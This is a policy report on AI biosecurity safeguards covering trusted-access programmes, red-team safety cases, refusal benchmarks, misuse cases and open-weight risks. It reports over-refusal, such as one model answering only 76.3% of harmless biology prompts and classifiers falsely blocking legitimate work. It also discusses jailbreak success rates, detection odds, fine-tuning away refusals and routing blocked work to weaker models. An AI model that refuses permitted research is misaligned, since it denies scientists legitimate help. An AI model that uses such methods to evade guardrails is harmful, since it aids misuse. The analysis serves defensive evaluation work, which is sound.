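OpenAI has separate access arrangements for its general models and for GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, which remains a limited research preview. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use the general models for legitimate biology, while its *Request access* covers GPT-Rosalind. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that sponsors the use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive work, such as detecting outbreaks and screening DNA orders.

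Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models with looser biology guardrails. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide from the consultancy IntuitionLabs, described the programme as invitation-only in early September 2026. By the time Mythos 5.2 was released in November, organisations could apply. Google DeepMind works more through partnerships. The company has formed more than 15 with governments, scientists and biosecurity groups, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*, though a partnership may not include access to a less restricted model.

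| Programme | Who it is for | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations doing legitimate life sciences work | OpenAI's general models for that work |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Eligible organisations worldwide, with a separate plan for academic laboratories at US universities | A specialised life sciences model, for approved users only |
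| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | Universities, non-profits, government-linked groups and smaller companies with defensive projects | Free use of GPT-Rosalind in their own software |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology guardrails |
| Google DeepMind, trusted access | Trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners | Advanced capabilities |

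A company deciding who gets access has to verify more than an applicant's name. Anthropic says in its ASL-3 report that its staff manually checked whether an organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and kept information secure. For GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI looks for organisations that do legitimate research, aim to improve human health, and have strong security and governance. In its Rosalind Biodefense Program, OpenAI asks applicants who will do the work, when and where, how they will share the results, and how they will control access.

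Scientific credentials alone are weak evidence that an applicant can be trusted. Some members of Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, were trained scientists. Checking the applicant's institution and project should help, because an attacker would then have to invent a plausible laboratory as well as a plausible identity. These checks would be much less useful against an insider at a real laboratory.

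Approved users therefore still need monitoring. Anthropic's policy allowed a version with weaker guardrails only if other controls gave equivalent assurance, and suggested combining vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and incident response plans. The company monitors what trusted customers do and searches for leaked account keys, because a stolen key could give an outsider that customer's exemption.

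These records may contain a drug company's most valuable secrets. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* acknowledges that customers had complained about data retention as well as guardrails. Universities could reasonably ask how long Anthropic keeps their conversations, who can read them, and whether Anthropic may use them for anything besides security. Vague answers may put off the careful institutions that a developer should most want in the programme.

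Applicants also need to know what happens if the company refuses them. OpenAI says it cannot give detailed feedback on rejected applications to Rosalind Biodefense, but it accepts revised ones. Organisations rejected for GPT-Rosalind may be eligible later. Reapplying is a poor substitute for an appeal, because the applicant may not know what to correct and the same company decides again. A regulator could require companies to give a short reason for a refusal and to let someone who was not involved in the first decision review it. The reason would have to be general enough that an impostor could not use it to get approved.

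### The access promised to Britain's new lab

Governments can also negotiate access on behalf of an institution. The British government says its AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in October 2026, will work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The lab will be an independent non-profit that works with universities, industry and the country's biosecurity centres.

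The Cabinet Office lists £100 million in government funding. OpenAI has promised another £100 million in computing and model credits, along with trusted access to its most capable relevant models through Rosalind Biodefense. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research and "will look to provide" trusted access to its Gemini and specialised science models, which is a weaker commitment.

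The companies' £200 million is therefore mostly a promise of their own products rather than cash. It may still be very useful, because cash alone can't buy a model that its developer sells only to vetted customers. But the lab will depend on companies that can change their models, prices or access rules. The government should probably keep a body that does not rely on those companies' support, such as its AI Security Institute, in charge of judging whether their guardrails are adequate.

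The arrangement could also help smaller groups. A university team that would struggle to convince an American company of its good intentions might be able to work through the lab, whose staff can meet the researchers and inspect the project. The lab would need enough staff to take on partners it doesn't already know.

### What researchers lose

The strongest objection to stricter guardrails is that they may lead to deaths by slowing work on vaccines and infectious diseases. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international organisation, aims to develop vaccines against new threats within 100 days, and OpenAI is giving it access to GPT-Rosalind. If a similar group had to wait a month for approval during an outbreak, it would lose nearly a third of those 100 days.

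The companies concede that their guardrails block legitimate work. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard guardrails can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial projects. Anthropic's 85% reduction in August implies that it later judged most of the biology requests it had been diverting from Fable 5 to be safe for the model to answer. Quick fixes can also make guardrails block more legitimate work. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic retrained a classifier to stop new jailbreaks, and false alarms on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

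None of this measures how many discoveries the guardrails delayed. A blocked researcher may rephrase the question, use another model, consult a colleague or give up, and these set the research back by very different amounts. Fable 5's users still get an answer from Opus 5, a capable model, so what they lose is the difference between the two models, which may be small for routine work and large for the hardest problems. Switching between models can also make research difficult to reproduce, so IntuitionLabs advises scientists to record which model answered and when.

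Biologists get less access than most other scientists. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, from August 2026, offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to academic and non-profit laboratories, but limited biologists and chemists to Opus-class models. The company said it was working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models for life scientists and had enrolled its first participants. Anthropic also offers free credits for research, but these don't exempt recipients from its usage policy or give them access to non-public models.

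Large institutions have an advantage when access depends on an application. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) names the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the equipment maker Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, a well-funded research organisation, among the first users of GPT-Rosalind. Such organisations have lawyers, security staff and administrators to complete applications. The application for Rosalind Biodefense has more than a dozen boxes, each allowing up to 2,500 characters. A small laboratory that badly needs the model can manage this, but the work may deter one that only wants to find out whether the model is useful.

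Supporters of managed access reply that joining should be made easier. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, reports that in June OpenAI opened the preview to eligible organisations worldwide and provided a managed workspace for those without an enterprise account. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate plan for American academic laboratories. Rosalind Biodefense is free and accepts applicants from any country. These changes weaken the claim that only big companies can get in, although a small laboratory outside the United States still has fewer ways to get access than one at an American university.

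The share of the loss that managed access recovers depends on who applies as well as who gets approved. Suppose 100 laboratories have good reasons to use the restricted model, 60 apply, and the company approves 80% of those, so 48 get access. Approving every applicant would raise this to 60, but a simpler application that persuaded 90 to apply would raise it to 72 at the same approval rate. A company that reports only its approval rate could therefore make its programme look much more open than it is.

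A developer can safely widen access only so far, because each additional user raises the chance of an incident. If each approved user has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of misusing the model or losing their account to someone who does, a programme with 100 users has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident each year, and one with 10,000 users has nearly a 1 in 10 chance. Better vetting and monitoring would lower the risk from each user, but they cost money and add to the burden on researchers.

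A developer could reduce this risk by unlocking only what each laboratory needs. A team developing a vaccine against one family of viruses could get help with those viruses and remain under the ordinary guardrails for everything else. The Frontier Model Forum lists a version of this idea, which it calls context-aware access control, but warns that it is hard to define the right contexts and verify users' credentials. Research also tends to move into related subjects, so laboratories would need a quick way to extend their permissions. Handling these requests seems a better use of reviewers' time than vetting a well-known vaccine laboratory's intentions again.

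## Checking whether the guardrails work

A developer that relies on guardrails still has to prove that they work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this kind of argument a *control safety case*. Such a case applies even if the model has a dangerous capability, because it rests on the measures that keep people from misusing it, whereas an *inability safety case* rests on evidence that the model lacks the capability.

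A control safety case is not obviously easier to make. A capability test measures one model at one time, whereas guardrails have to hold for months against many people, some of them looking for weaknesses. There is also no settled way to test whether guardrails will hold. The Frontier Model Forum does not say which combination of guardrails works best, because researchers are still working out how to measure resilience to new attacks. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026) adds that there is no agreed way to compare guardrails between models, or to decide how much stronger they should become as models improve.

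### Turning red-team hours into a risk estimate

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the argument for an imaginary developer. Without guardrails, its chatbot could help novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. The developer sets a limit on expected harm per year and has to argue that the guarded model stays below it.

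Specialists first write a set of requests that represent the help an attacker would need. A red team then tries to get the guarded model to fulfil them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the unguarded model's answer) and records how long each tester spent getting past the guardrails. This gives a curve for each tester that relates time spent to requests fulfilled. The testers should be more skilled than most novices and earn large payments for success. They should not own shares in the company, because that would give them a reason to fail.

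Account bans need to be handled separately, because testers who are repeatedly banned spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main exercise, testers keep their accounts, and the developer adds a time penalty whenever it would have banned them. A second team works out how large that penalty should be.

The developer next estimates how much the delay reduces the risk. Let *a* be the expected number of attempts per year, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, *f(t)* the distribution of how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and *p(t)* the chance that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds. The annual risk is

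R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Clymer and colleagues assume that guardrails change only p(t), by making everything take longer. If an attacker makes Q requests a day with an unguarded model, r requests take r/Q days. With guardrails they take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the extra time estimated from the red team's results. An attacker with the same answers has the same chance of success, however long it took to get them:

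p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

The developer calculates R for the guarded model and for a world without the model. The difference is the risk that the release adds.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 novices a year attempt an attack, that each needs 60 answers, and that a model without guardrails supplies two a day. The work then takes 30 days, and 60 of the 100 would keep going that long. If guardrails add a day per answer, the work takes 90 days and only 20 persist. If each person who finishes has a 1% chance of success, the guardrails reduce the expected number of successful attacks from 0.6 to 0.2 a year. If the expected number without the model is 0.1, releasing it with guardrails adds 0.1 attacks a year, instead of the 0.5 it would add without them.

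A real developer would have to guess many of these inputs too. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they list only expert assessment as evidence for several of its claims. The proportional reduction is probably more reliable than the absolute risk, because a and D cancel out when the developer compares the model with and without guardrails. In the example, guardrails prevent two-thirds of the successes whether 100 novices try or 1,000. But a regulator who sets an absolute limit still has to rely on guesses about a and D, and even the proportion depends on how long attackers persist.

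The argument also depends on two claims that the red team cannot test. The first is that the model could push the risk above the limit only by helping novices, and the second is that nobody outside the company is likely to remove the guardrails. Both are doubtful for a leading model, because skilled teams may also benefit from it and a thief could run stolen weights without the classifiers. The developer would need a separate argument for each claim.

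### What triggers a response after release

A good result before release can go out of date once the public starts finding weaknesses and sharing them. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, the red team therefore keeps working after release, sometimes for months, and follows up new jailbreaks just as users would. The developer updates the risk estimate with each finding. If the estimate is heading above the limit, the developer has one month to repair the guardrails or restrict access to the model, even if no incident has occurred.

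Whether a month is short enough depends on how quickly an attacker can exploit a weakness. Clymer and colleagues simulated a release in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the guardrails useless. Novices still needed time to do the work, so with the example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit. A developer that acted within a month would have done so before the risk passed the limit.

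The same plan would not work for harm that takes only a few days or a few requests, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open. It would also fail if a company hesitated to withdraw a profitable product. A regulator should probably get the trigger and the deadline in writing before release.

### When the red team gets through

Red teams still find ways past the guardrails on leading models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about half when they get ten attempts, although the rate has been falling. That figure covers attacks in general, not requests for biological help specifically. Guardrails may still be useful, because an attacker who eventually gets through may lose a lot of time and attract attention first.

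If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts means each attempt has about a 7% chance. An attacker who needed 50 answers would then make about 750 attempts, of which 700 would fail. If each failure carried a 1% chance that the company would notice and close the account, the attacker would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of finishing unnoticed.

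An attacker with a universal jailbreak needs to get through the guardrails only once. That takes about 15 attempts on average, and the attacker has an 87% chance of going unnoticed. The same is true of an expert who needs a single answer. Delay and detection therefore protect well against a novice who must beat the guardrails repeatedly, but much less against anyone else. A red team's report should distinguish between a method that works once and one that works for nearly every question.

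### Refusing the right questions

Guardrails can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat them. *BioTIER*, which SecureBio completed in July 2026, measures whether models refuse dangerous questions and answer harmless ones when the user simply asks. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and each prompt went through three rounds of expert review.

The prompts fall into three tiers. "Catastrophe Avoidance" has 249 prompts on a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, and models should refuse them for all ordinary users, including scientists. "Biomedical DURC" (dual-use research of concern) has 149 prompts that models should refuse for the public but could answer for verified researchers. "Related Biology" has 144 harmless prompts, some of them close to dangerous subjects, that models should always answer.

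SecureBio put each prompt to 52 models from ten developers, ten times per model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the two restricted tiers, refusing 96.4% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the time, and the least cautious model, an older open-weight one, only 5.6%. On the harmless tier, most models answered more than 98% of the time, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the time.

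SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes these wrong refusals mostly to misjudgements close to the boundary, rather than to blanket refusal of biology. Defining the boundary more clearly might therefore reduce them without increasing the number of dangerous answers.

A high average refusal rate can hide a serious gap. A single theme, which SecureBio does not name, accounted for 42–45% of the dangerous prompts that the four most cautious models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme. Reporting results by category of biological risk, as GovAI recommends companies do, would expose gaps like this.

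SecureBio then tested four of the models again on 2 July, with the same prompts and grading.

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, May | Dangerous prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

The guardrails had evidently changed even though the models' names had not. Gemini's gain came with a switch to refusals by the system around the model, which had previously done all the refusing itself. None of the four models moved by more than about two percentage points on the harmless prompts, so Google appears to have made its guardrails much stricter with little effect on ordinary users. The falls for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 are more worrying for a regulator, because approving either model on the May results would have meant relying on figures that were out of date within weeks.

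*BioTIER* is a limited test of containment. It counts any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, even if the answer is wrong and would mislead an attacker. It also leaves out jailbreaks, long conversations and languages other than English, so a good score shows only that the guardrails work against people who ask directly. A poor score is still good evidence that the guardrails are weak.

### Which guardrail did the work?

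A refusal rate does not show which layer produced the refusals. This matters if a developer claims credit for several layers when only one is doing anything. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, tried to separate them by placing additional controls on top of commercial models. Each control could let an answer through, add a warning, remove part of it or refuse. ("Uplift" in the title means a change in benchmark scores, not in what a person can do.)

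Mahato's main measure was selectivity, the rate at which the whole system intervened on risky questions minus the rate on matching benign ones. Total selectivity is the sum of the contributions from the provider's own guardrails and the added control. To pass, a combination had to show positive selectivity and keep interventions on legitimate biology questions below 20%, with an allowance for chance.

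Two of the six combinations passed, but both used the same Claude Opus model, whose own guardrails supplied 55.3 percentage points of selectivity. One added control contributed nothing, and the other reduced the total by 4.3 points. Anyone who looked only at the final results might have credited the added controls for selectivity that came from the model provider's guardrails.

Mahato then tried both combinations on 104 new pairs of questions. Both still intervened more often on the risky questions, but they also intervened on too many benign ones. The data were compatible with rates as high as 51.8% of benign questions for one combination and 40.9% for the other, far above the 20% limit. An attempt to repeat the test with another provider could not start because the chosen model was unavailable.

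The study also could not establish whether a warning or a partial deletion made an answer safe. Mahato tested automated checkers on 7,200 judgements, and none was reliable enough to use. The study therefore supports the fairly modest conclusion that one provider's guardrails can distinguish risky questions from benign ones to a useful degree. It did not find that the added controls helped or that any system removed the dangerous content, and it did not measure biological risk.

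### One harmful request in a million

Dangerous prompts outnumber harmless ones in *BioTIER* by almost three to one. In ordinary use they are extremely rare, and this changes what a good score means. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one request in a million is harmful. A classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. The number of false flags for each harmful request it catches is

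(0.005 × 999,999) / (0.95 × 1) ≈ 5,263,

or about 5,300. Catching every harmful request would only reduce this to 5,000, whereas cutting the false-flag rate to 0.05% would reduce it to about 530. A company that advertises the share of attacks its classifier catches has left out the more important number. GovAI asks developers to publish false-positive rates for this kind of comparison.

These odds may be acceptable for blocking a single answer, since the user can rephrase the question or get a reply from a weaker model, but they are far too poor for automatic bans. A biologist who sends 100 harmless requests has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. Requiring five flags before a ban would cut the chance of a wrongful ban to about one in 6,300 if the errors were independent, but a classifier that wrongly flags one of a virologist's questions will probably flag the next one too. A count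 of flags may therefore pick out vaccine laboratories as readily as attackers.

Human reviewers can consider the context, but there may be too much for them to read. With ten million requests a day, the same classifier would produce about 50,000 false flags. At five minutes each, more than 500 people would have to work eight-hour days to find nine or ten harmful requests, and they would probably get bored and miss some. A second, slower classifier that kept 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones would leave about 500 a day, which half a dozen people could handle. This only works if the second classifier doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes.

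Penalties should therefore get heavier only as the evidence gets stronger. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer blocks individual requests immediately, temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, and warns the user before a ban. A person reviews the record before the developer reports anyone to the authorities.

### Five cases from real use

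Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the closest thing so far to a field test. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and describes the five biological cases in detail.

| Research | What happened |
|---|---|
| A grant application to study changes that make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity | The classifier blocked the requests |
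| Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | The work went through two weaker models |
| A grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour |
| A catalogue of venom toxins and software to optimise them, with medical aims | Largely unimpeded |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Largely unimpeded |

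In the chikungunya case, the classifier worked as Anthropic designed it to. The request led investigators to an unauthorised service that gave scientists in unsupported countries access to American models. Its operator arranged for other companies' more permissive models to answer requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days, and Claude later gave editorial help with the project's research documents. A block by one company may therefore be more likely to move part of a project elsewhere than to stop it.

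The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all of them with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models block such work. This fits the *BioTIER* results, in which Sonnet 4 refused only 28.1% of dangerous prompts and Haiku 4.5 only 41.1%. Anthropic estimates that the two models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less help than a stronger model would have given. If that is right, the guardrails reduced the help the researcher got but did not stop the work. A company that puts lighter guardrails on its weaker models will have to reconsider them as those models improve.

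The classifier largely allowed the other three cases. It allowed the orthopoxvirus proposal because the aim was to weaken a virus, although Anthropic notes that the same knowledge could help someone preserve or enhance the virus's defences. The classifier was not meant to block the toxin cases. It is designed to keep novices away from known, potentially catastrophic weapons, and these cases involved specialists working on new molecules that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot allow the benefits of such work while preventing the harm, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

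Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It could see their messages and sometimes their institutions, but not what anyone meant to do with the results. The scientists may not have known either. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Anthropic also cites a 2026 American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The assessment makes suspicion reasonable in general, but it is weak evidence about a particular laboratory.

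Concealment is also ambiguous, because a scientist in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude for any purpose. But in both toxin cases, it let Anthropic ban the accounts for breaking its location rules, without deciding what the scientists intended. If the same people had worked in a country that Anthropic serves, the company would have had to judge the biology.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The search covered only institutions that Anthropic already had reason to watch, so the results don't show how common misuse is.

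The report is an incomplete test of the guardrails because it can include only what Anthropic noticed, and it doesn't show how much the company missed. None of the five cases involved a novice. The classifiers may have deterred novices, few may have tried, or Anthropic may have found the scientists' cases more notable. The evidence from real use is therefore weakest for novices, whom the guardrails were mainly built to stop.

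### Letting outsiders check

Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, the countries and some of the biological details. This protects scientists who may be innocent, but it means outsiders must largely take the company's word for how well its guardrails performed. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, judged the published evidence from OpenAI and especially Anthropic decent, but short of a full safety case. It found almost no information about the guardrails in Google DeepMind's report.

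Outside testers need access to more than the finished product. SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the one they will release, and another without safety filters or safety training. GovAI recommends judging each major way of offering a model separately, because the same model may have different guardrails on different platforms. A good result for a public chatbot would not cover the version that vetted laboratories use.

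Someone also has to be responsible for acting on what the testers find. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that government officials had to improvise when Anthropic released Fable to the public amid fears that people could get round its guardrails. The officials passed on their concerns through informal channels.

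## Models that anyone can download, and specialised biology models

Anthropic could respond to the five cases in its September 2026 report because it runs Claude on its own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot see what users ask, repair a weak guardrail or withdraw the model, and users can remove the model's refusals through further training.

Steph Guerra's team at RAND recently tested a few open-weight models. In her interview with RAND, Guerra calls their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of the most advanced models available, but she does not name the models tested or say how far they trailed. The team also found that removing the models' safeguards was cheap and within reach of many capable actors. Guerra would like developers to build safeguards that resist tampering, but is unsure whether anyone ever will.

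A developer that cannot show that an open-weight model is safe enough to release therefore has few other safeguards to rely on, and the decision depends mostly on evidence gathered before release. That evidence has to be stronger than for a hosted model, because a mistake lasts longer. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model that passed its tests has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model causes an expected 1,000 deaths a year. If the developer hosts the model, notices the danger after three months and withdraws it, the expected toll is 25 deaths. If the weights are public and the danger lasts five years, it is 500. The tests would have to cut the chance of a mistake from 10% to 0.5% to bring the expected toll back to 25.

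Five years may be too pessimistic. If another developer would have published an equally capable model six months later, the first release adds only six months of harm, or 50 expected deaths. But this calculation again uses a moving baseline, which hides the total increase in harm from many such releases.

### Testing what an attacker could make of it

An attacker can *fine-tune* an open-weight model (train the finished model further) and may be able to give it abilities that the released version lacks. A demonstration therefore has to cover the versions that a capable attacker could make, as well as the released version with its guardrails off.

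In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models, OpenAI tried to answer two questions set out in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The second was whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology.

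In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do with a model that OpenAI had released for download. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, and could modify such a model but not build one from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they made a version that almost never refused and was as good at biology as they could make it. On one test of long written answers, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat human experts. Testing only the released version would therefore have missed what the model could do once modified.

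On the first question, Wallace and colleagues compared the modified model with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. The modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology benchmarks and did worse on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. The modified model was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after this fine-tuning.

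The answer to the second question was less clear, and Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability. The modified model was generally the most capable open-weight model in the comparison, and scored about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's R1 on the SecureBio tests. On most tests, however, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. The researchers had not fine-tuned the rival models, so the real difference was probably smaller than the difference in scores.

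This is a good template for a demonstration, because it assumes a strong attacker, names its baselines and includes tests designed by an outside organisation. But it measured how well the model answered questions, not what people could do with the answers. It also used 2025 training methods, and an attacker can keep a copy of the model and modify it years later with whatever methods exist then. The finding on High also depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. The margin may not have been wide, since OpenAI had already treated its newer ChatGPT agent as High.

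Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises letting developers design and grade their own tests without outside oversight. It adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models without comparable evaluations. That comparison favours OpenAI, which did test its model, but it doesn't answer the objection about oversight.

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to the risks of open weights, then reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

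Outsiders have done some of the missing work. SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on computer security and biology tasks, and that it refused none of SaferAI's tasks in either field. Governments can learn from tests like these that a public model is dangerous, but the results come too late to affect its release.

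If a developer repeated OpenAI's exercise today, the first claim, that the model stays below the threshold even after modification, would probably be harder to defend, because open-weight models are now only months behind hosted models that their developers could not confirm were below it. The second claim, that the release adds little, would probably be easier to defend, because so many capable models are already available. A regulator should therefore decide in advance whether the second claim is enough by itself, since almost any open-weight model that does not lead the field could then pass.

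### Leaving dangerous material out

Filtering hazardous material out of a model's training data is attractive because the protection stays with the weights after release. If the model never learned the answer, removing its refusals does not help an attacker.

OpenAI tried a mild form of data filtering when it trained gpt-oss, cutting several biology datasets by about half. It did not do this for o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability. When Wallace and colleagues stopped both models from refusing, the models did about equally well on biology. Halving the data had no substantial effect, perhaps because the remaining half taught much the same things. More hopefully, Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may also gain little by training the model on more biology text.

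A different weakness of more thorough filtering is that a model can still use information someone gives it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites the "Deep Ignorance" experiments of O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in which a language model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a document containing the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper. A company hosting the model could watch for this, but nobody can watch a downloaded copy, and no tamper-resistant safeguard against it exists yet.

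The filtering may still help against novices, because someone has to find the right document. Human experts search for technical answers better than other people do. The same may be true of models, so a model trained on filtered data might be worse at finding the material as well as at recalling it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, nobody has tested this directly in large models. It seems worth testing soon, since the result would show whether filtering protects against the people most likely to need a model's help.

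Developers also need a way to show that the knowledge is gone. They often use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a set of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Chan and colleagues caution that a lower score on it does not prove that the capability is completely gone or that it will stay gone.

Filtering training data has had clearer effects on biological design tools than on language models. ESM3's developers left viral proteins out of the data used to train this protein-generating model, which noticeably reduced its performance on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, and the model did poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. This may be because a genome model has few other ways to learn what viral genomes look like, whereas a language model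 can learn virology from many kinds of text.

Leaving data out of training does not necessarily limit a model permanently. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training on the excluded kind of data restored some of Evo 2's ability. It also made the model better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity, an ability vaccine researchers want. The exclusion therefore makes the model less useful to honest users, and an attacker who has the data and some skill can partly undo it.

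### Controlling the data itself

If anyone can put the data back, it may make more sense to control the data. More than 100 researchers endorsed such controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the risks of genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much each type would contribute to dangerous capabilities in an AI model. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest covers data on changes that make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form.

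Scientists could use the most sensitive data inside a *trusted research environment*. In these environments, researchers send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a risk check can leave. OpenSAFELY, in England, already handles health records this way. For the most hazardous data, the environment would also stop researchers from taking out the weights of any model they trained there, so nobody could publish the model.

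Data controls could make open release safer in other cases by making it harder for attackers to get the data they would need for harmful fine-tuning. But the proposal covers newly created data, and nobody can recall the viral genomes that are already public. It also assumes that the most dangerous ingredient is experimental data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour, but some models already predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they will have to revise their levels if such models become good enough. No one has shown that trusted research environments can handle very large AI training runs, either.

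The harm to science depends on how narrow the top levels are. Rivera (2025) points out in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, that biological data is already scarce compared with the text available to language models, so strict controls could hold back useful tools. Rivera recommends that the government fund large, well-organised datasets and restrict only the riskiest parts. Researchers would get better data in return for accepting some checks. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak.

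### Releasing in stages

A developer can gather more evidence by releasing a model in stages. It might first offer the model on its own servers, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them only if nothing has gone wrong. Rivera cites a GovAI report that argues staged release and similar methods could provide many of the benefits of open weights.

Staged release is better at revealing unexpected capabilities than at showing that nobody will abuse them. Suppose 10,000 people use the hosted version, and the company would notice any misuse but finds none. It can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 users would misuse the model. If a million similar people later download the weights, up to about 300 of them could still misuse it. The rate may also be higher among downloaders, because someone planning an attack has good reason to wait for the version that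 nobody monitors.

### Rules for biological design tools

University groups make many of the biological design tools and often publish them so that others can check and improve them. Guerra told Axios that she worries more about these open tools and datasets than about those of drug companies, which already restrict access to much of what they produce (Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026)).

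Managed access would keep such a tool on a server, where the developer can monitor requests and prevent further training. Rivera raises three objections. Security experts have not told developers which threats to guard against, so it is unclear which tools need protection, who should run the system and who should have access. Scientists would find it harder to build on a tool they cannot modify. Few university groups could afford to run a managed access system. Rivera concludes that managed access is probably wrong for current tools, although more powerful ones may soon justify it.

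Testing before release, which Pannu and colleagues favour, avoids some of these costs. A group pays for a test once, but must pay for servers and vetting for as long as people use the tool. If the tool passes, the group can publish it as usual.

But a test also needs a clear account of the threat, so Rivera's first objection still applies. Rivera wants government bodies to define the capabilities of concern and the levels that should trigger further review. A limit on computing power would be simpler to apply, but a specialised model can be very capable without using much.

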